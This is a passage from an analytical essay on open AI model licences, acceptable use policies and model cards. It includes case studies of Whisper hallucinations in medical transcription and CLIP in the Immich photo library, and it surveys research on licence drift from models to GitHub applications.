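|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety is probably too high. It appears to come from a keyword search, and the keywords include "capabilities", "availability" and "environment". Praise for a model's "multilingual capabilities" could therefore count as a mention of both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

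The figure for use policies depends on whether one counts Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2 per cent of the sample. Chae and colleagues left the policy out because Alibaba doesn't mention it in the models' cards or licences. Including it would raise the figure to about 40 per cent. Leaving it out makes sense, because a user could read a Qwen model's card and licence without learning that the policy exists.

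Of the 106 models that count as having a policy, 89 have it in a custom licence. The other 17 are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. By contrast, 307 of the 500 models have permissive licences.

### The conflict with permissive licences

A permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets people use, change and sell the work for any purpose, provided they keep the licence text and certain notices. Apache 2.0 was the most common licence in the sample, with 223 models.

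Chae and colleagues argue that publishers can't effectively combine such a licence with limits on use. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to copy, change and distribute the work. Section 4 sets out the conditions for passing it on, and none of them concerns its purpose. If a publisher releases a model under Apache 2.0 and prohibits some uses on a separate web page, a user can answer that the licence already allows them. (The paper also cites Section 9 to show that users needn't accept the licence. But Section 9, which the paper reprints, is about offering warranties. The main argument doesn't depend on it.)

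If Alibaba made users accept its usage policy before downloading Qwen, the agreement would bind those users, but Apache 2.0 would still let them give the weights to people who had never agreed to the policy.

The proposed remedy is a new version of Apache 2.0 written for models. It covers "intellectual property or other rights", so it doesn't rely on copyright alone. It also attaches an acceptable use policy, borrowed from Llama 4, as an exhibit. If a user seriously breaches the policy, the publisher can end the licence immediately, and the user must stop using and sharing the model.

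The draft also gives the model card a legal role. Anyone who distributes a changed version has to state in the card that they changed the model and keep the original card's attribution notices. The rest of the card would still be advice. If the firm wrote that it hadn't tested its classifier on short messages, a user who tried it on them wouldn't break any term.

Chae and colleagues want publishers to use this licence together with standardised use policies and the safety card they also propose.

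### The case against restricting use

Many supporters of open source reject use restrictions on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not approve licences that restrict use in particular fields of work, so an arms manufacturer has the same rights to open-source code as a hospital. The rewritten Apache licence would not meet that definition, and a publisher who adopted it might also lose the open-source exemption from the EU's documentation duties.

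Restrictions also make models harder to combine. A developer who builds a product from five models with five different policies has to comply with all of them. Some software licences, including the GPL, forbid developers from adding restrictions when they redistribute the code, which can make it legally difficult to ship GPL code and a restricted model as one work.

Chae and colleagues cite Kevin Klyman's criticism that private companies write use policies on their own and reveal little about how they enforce them. Klyman argues that restrictions are defensible if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on producing child abuse material easily meets this standard, but a ban on "high-risk use cases", one of the headings in the comparison of Qwen's policy, may not meet it.

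The most practical objection to use restrictions is that publishers can't enforce them. Meta can't see what people do with Llama 4 on their own computers, and if it found a violation, it might have to sue in another country. Fraudsters won't read the licence, so the restrictions may mostly affect people who were unlikely to cause harm, such as a hospital whose lawyers reject a model because its licence mentions medicine.

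Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult but argue that policies can work without lawsuits. Repositories could make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading, let them report misuse, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Removal would not affect copies that people already have. The paper makes a good case that a separate policy adds little to an Apache licence. It provides no evidence that a stricter licence would change what users do, and lists the effect on misuse as a question for future research.

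### Whisper in medical transcription

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Hugging Face's *Whisper*, the card for the large-v3 version, is partly copied from OpenAI's original card. It recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where errors could have serious results. It also warns that the model may produce text that nobody spoke, and strongly advises testing it in the setting where it will be used. The licence is Apache 2.0. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that once a model is public, nobody can restrict it to "intended" uses.

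Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invents text. They ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's paid service in spring 2023 and confirmed invented passages in 187 of the transcripts, or 1.4 per cent. They judged 38 per cent of these passages harmful, for example because a passage added violence or a false health condition. The recordings were interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, and with a comparison group. Whisper invented text more often for people who paused for longer.

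The true rate in that sample may be higher. The researchers found candidates by running recordings through Whisper twice and looking for differences between the transcripts, so they would have missed any passage that Whisper invented in the same words both times. The sample also contained no medical consultations, so the rate in a clinic could be higher or lower.

Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had already started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe and summarise appointments. Schellmann is also a co-author of *Careless Whisper*. Researchers had found an invented medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics", in Whisper's output. Nabla's tool erased the original audio, so nobody could later check a transcript against it.

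Nabla (2024) replied that it used its own model, trained from Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical recordings, rather than Whisper as released. It said its software checked each statement in a note against the transcript. Nabla also reminded clinicians to review the notes, and let them keep the audio if their employer and the patient agreed. These are sensible precautions, but checking a note against the transcript can't reveal an error in the transcript. A doctor reviewing the note would probably notice a nonexistent antibiotic but might miss a plausible detail that the patient never mentioned.

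Raison and Humeau's later post, *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, reported that Nabla's model invented nothing on the 187 recordings that the researchers had picked out because Whisper failed on them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a retrained model could fail on different recordings. Nabla would have learned more by running the model on all 13,140 recordings or on new consultations. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a bulletin for the health sector, reasonably cautioned against assuming that Nabla's product had the same faults as Whisper.

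Nabla does not appear to have broken any terms. It built on OpenAI's released model, whose licence permits use for any purpose, and the model card's recommendation against high-risk uses is only advice. How far Nabla disregarded that advice is debatable. Medical notes clearly influence decisions, but the card also suggests fine-tuning, and its warnings describe the original weights, not Nabla's.

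Different terms apply to customers of OpenAI's paid service. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, Fox reports OpenAI's statement that its usage policies "prohibit" certain high-stakes uses of Whisper through the service, while the card for the open model includes "recommendations". Fox names Hint Health, which had added the paid service to its app so doctors could record and transcribe consultations. If OpenAI counted this as a prohibited use, Hint Health would be in breach of contract for doing much the same thing as Nabla. Fox doesn't report that OpenAI took that view, and transcribing a consultation may not count as making a decision.

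The advice can also change as other companies redistribute the model. Microsoft advises in its catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large*, that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains", which is milder than recommending against such use. NVIDIA offers a version of large-v3 as "ready for commercial use" under its own licence agreement, with a link to OpenAI's card. A hospital could therefore receive different advice and terms depending on where it got the model.

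The released weights still have the fault. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which large-v3 produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.9 per cent on another set and cut it to 27.3 per cent by adjusting the model's internal activity. These rates don't apply to whole consultations, which are mostly speech, but they suggest that developers should remove long silences before using the model.

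### CLIP in a photo library

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. OpenAI's *Model Card* for one version puts any deployed use out of scope, whether commercial or not. OpenAI explains that CLIP's performance varies greatly with the categories a user chooses, so each task needs its own tests. The company also rules out surveillance and facial recognition, however well the model performs.

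That version had 6.4 million downloads in one month in 2026. Downloads alone don't prove that anyone deployed it, since researchers download models too.

Immich, a photo library that people run on their own computers, provides clearer evidence. Its documentation describes a search feature that uses models like CLIP to find pictures from a description. The project's developers converted one of OpenAI's CLIP models for this feature and published it as *ViT-B-32__openai*. A user in the forum thread *What CLIP Machine Learning Model can I use for Immich?* describes it as the default. The original model's card on Hugging Face contains the same exclusion of deployed uses.

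Immich's developers disregarded OpenAI's advice, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have restricted how the model could be used. According to a note with another copy of CLIP, Hugging Face's *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)*, OpenAI published the code under the MIT licence and never issued a separate licence for the weights. If the MIT licence covers the weights, it allows their use for any purpose. If it doesn't, and copyright protects them, nobody has clear permission to copy them, even for research.

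The likely harm from a failed photo search is also small, since someone just has to scroll to find a holiday picture. OpenAI's exclusion treats this use the same as a hospital using CLIP to sort X-rays, which gives users little reason to take the exclusion seriously. Other publishers have copied it without much thought. The Hugging Face card for a later CLIP model from the research group LAION repeats the ban on deployment directly after listing downstream uses that include image classification and guiding image generators.

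### Following licences into applications

Several research teams have looked for patterns beyond Whisper and CLIP by searching GitHub for programs that load models from Hugging Face and comparing each program's licence with the model's.

In *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) used data from February 2023 and found that 32 per cent of 159,132 models stated a licence. They also found 707 possible licence conflicts among 17,365 GitHub projects that used Hugging Face models. In each, a project with a permissive licence used a model with a more restrictive one. For example, a Slovenian language project under Apache 2.0 used a model whose licence requires adaptations to keep the same terms.

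The 707 conflicts are pairings of a model with a project, and a project can use several models. They make up 54 per cent of the 1,310 pairings that involved a restrictively licensed model, but only about 0.6 per cent of all pairings. The conflicts involve just two licences, GPL 3.0 and CC BY-SA 4.0, neither of which forbids any purpose. Pepe and colleagues classed the OpenRAIL licences as permissive, so their count doesn't measure whether people respect limits on use.

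Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found a much higher rate. They examined 362,424 links between popular models and GitHub repositories and classified 128,568 of them, or 35.5 per cent, as violations. They call the loss of licence obligations between model and repository "licence drift".

Most of the difference comes from how the researchers treated licences written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL and Llama's. In 84.9 per cent of the violations, a model with such a licence was used in a repository with a permissive one. Without these cases, the violation rate would be about 5 per cent. When they applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same links, they found rates of 1.1 and 3.2 per cent.

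It is unclear whether these cases are violations. A developer can put their own code under the MIT licence and leave the model under its original terms. Jewitt and colleagues recognise this, but point out that machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include those terms, and that hardly any of the repositories did. Many programs, however, contain only the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when run. Pepe and colleagues still consider such a program a derivative work, though they acknowledge that interpretations differ. If a court decided that the developers of these programs had not distributed the model, many of the 128,568 cases might not be breaches.

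*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced complete chains from training data through models to applications. In the 87,639 chains where every licence was known, machine-learning licences were carried forward in only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence did not carry that licence forward. Someone who builds on one of those applications may never learn that the model's licence prohibits certain uses.

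Developers probably pay little attention to model licences of any kind, so they may drop these licences without disliking the restrictions. They also neglect much lighter duties. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 per cent of models labelled with a permissive licence lacked the full licence text. Even when a model came with the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent of applications kept the notice.

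| Study | Sample | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepe and colleagues, 2024 | 17,365 GitHub projects | 707 possible conflicts | Mismatched licences, excluding limits on use |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | 362,424 links from models to repositories | 35.5% classified as violations | Mismatched licences, mostly machine-learning licences |
| Jewitt and colleagues, February 2026 | 28,724 chains with permissive licences throughout | 5.75% of applications kept the model's notice | Compliance with a basic licence condition |
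| Jewitt and colleagues, July 2026 | 87,639 chains with known licences | Machine-learning licences survived 4.2% of steps to applications | Whether the licence category is passed on |

### What public code cannot reveal

None of these four studies observed what people did with a model. A developer who drops StarCoder's licence and builds a tool for students may have failed to pass on its terms, but nobody has used the model for a prohibited purpose. The studies would still count this case against compliance. They would count a developer who copied the licence perfectly as compliant, even if that developer then broke it by using the model for surveillance.

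The samples are also limited to public code. Most companies keep their products' code private, and a person who runs a model at home may leave no public record. The small firm's complaint sorter would not appear in any of the four studies, whatever the firm used it for. The three studies by Jewitt and colleagues cover mainly popular models, and the two from 2026 include only models whose publishers, or a parent model's publishers, declared their training data.

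The published rates may not hold for these private uses. A large company with lawyers may check licences more carefully than a hobbyist on GitHub, while someone who plans to misuse a model has good reason not to publish the code. There is also no reliable estimate of how many users follow a card's advice, because a researcher would need to know both what the card excluded and what each user did. OpenAI could look for prohibited uses in the records of its paid service, but the public record for the CLIP weights is a monthly download count, which doesn't show how people use them.
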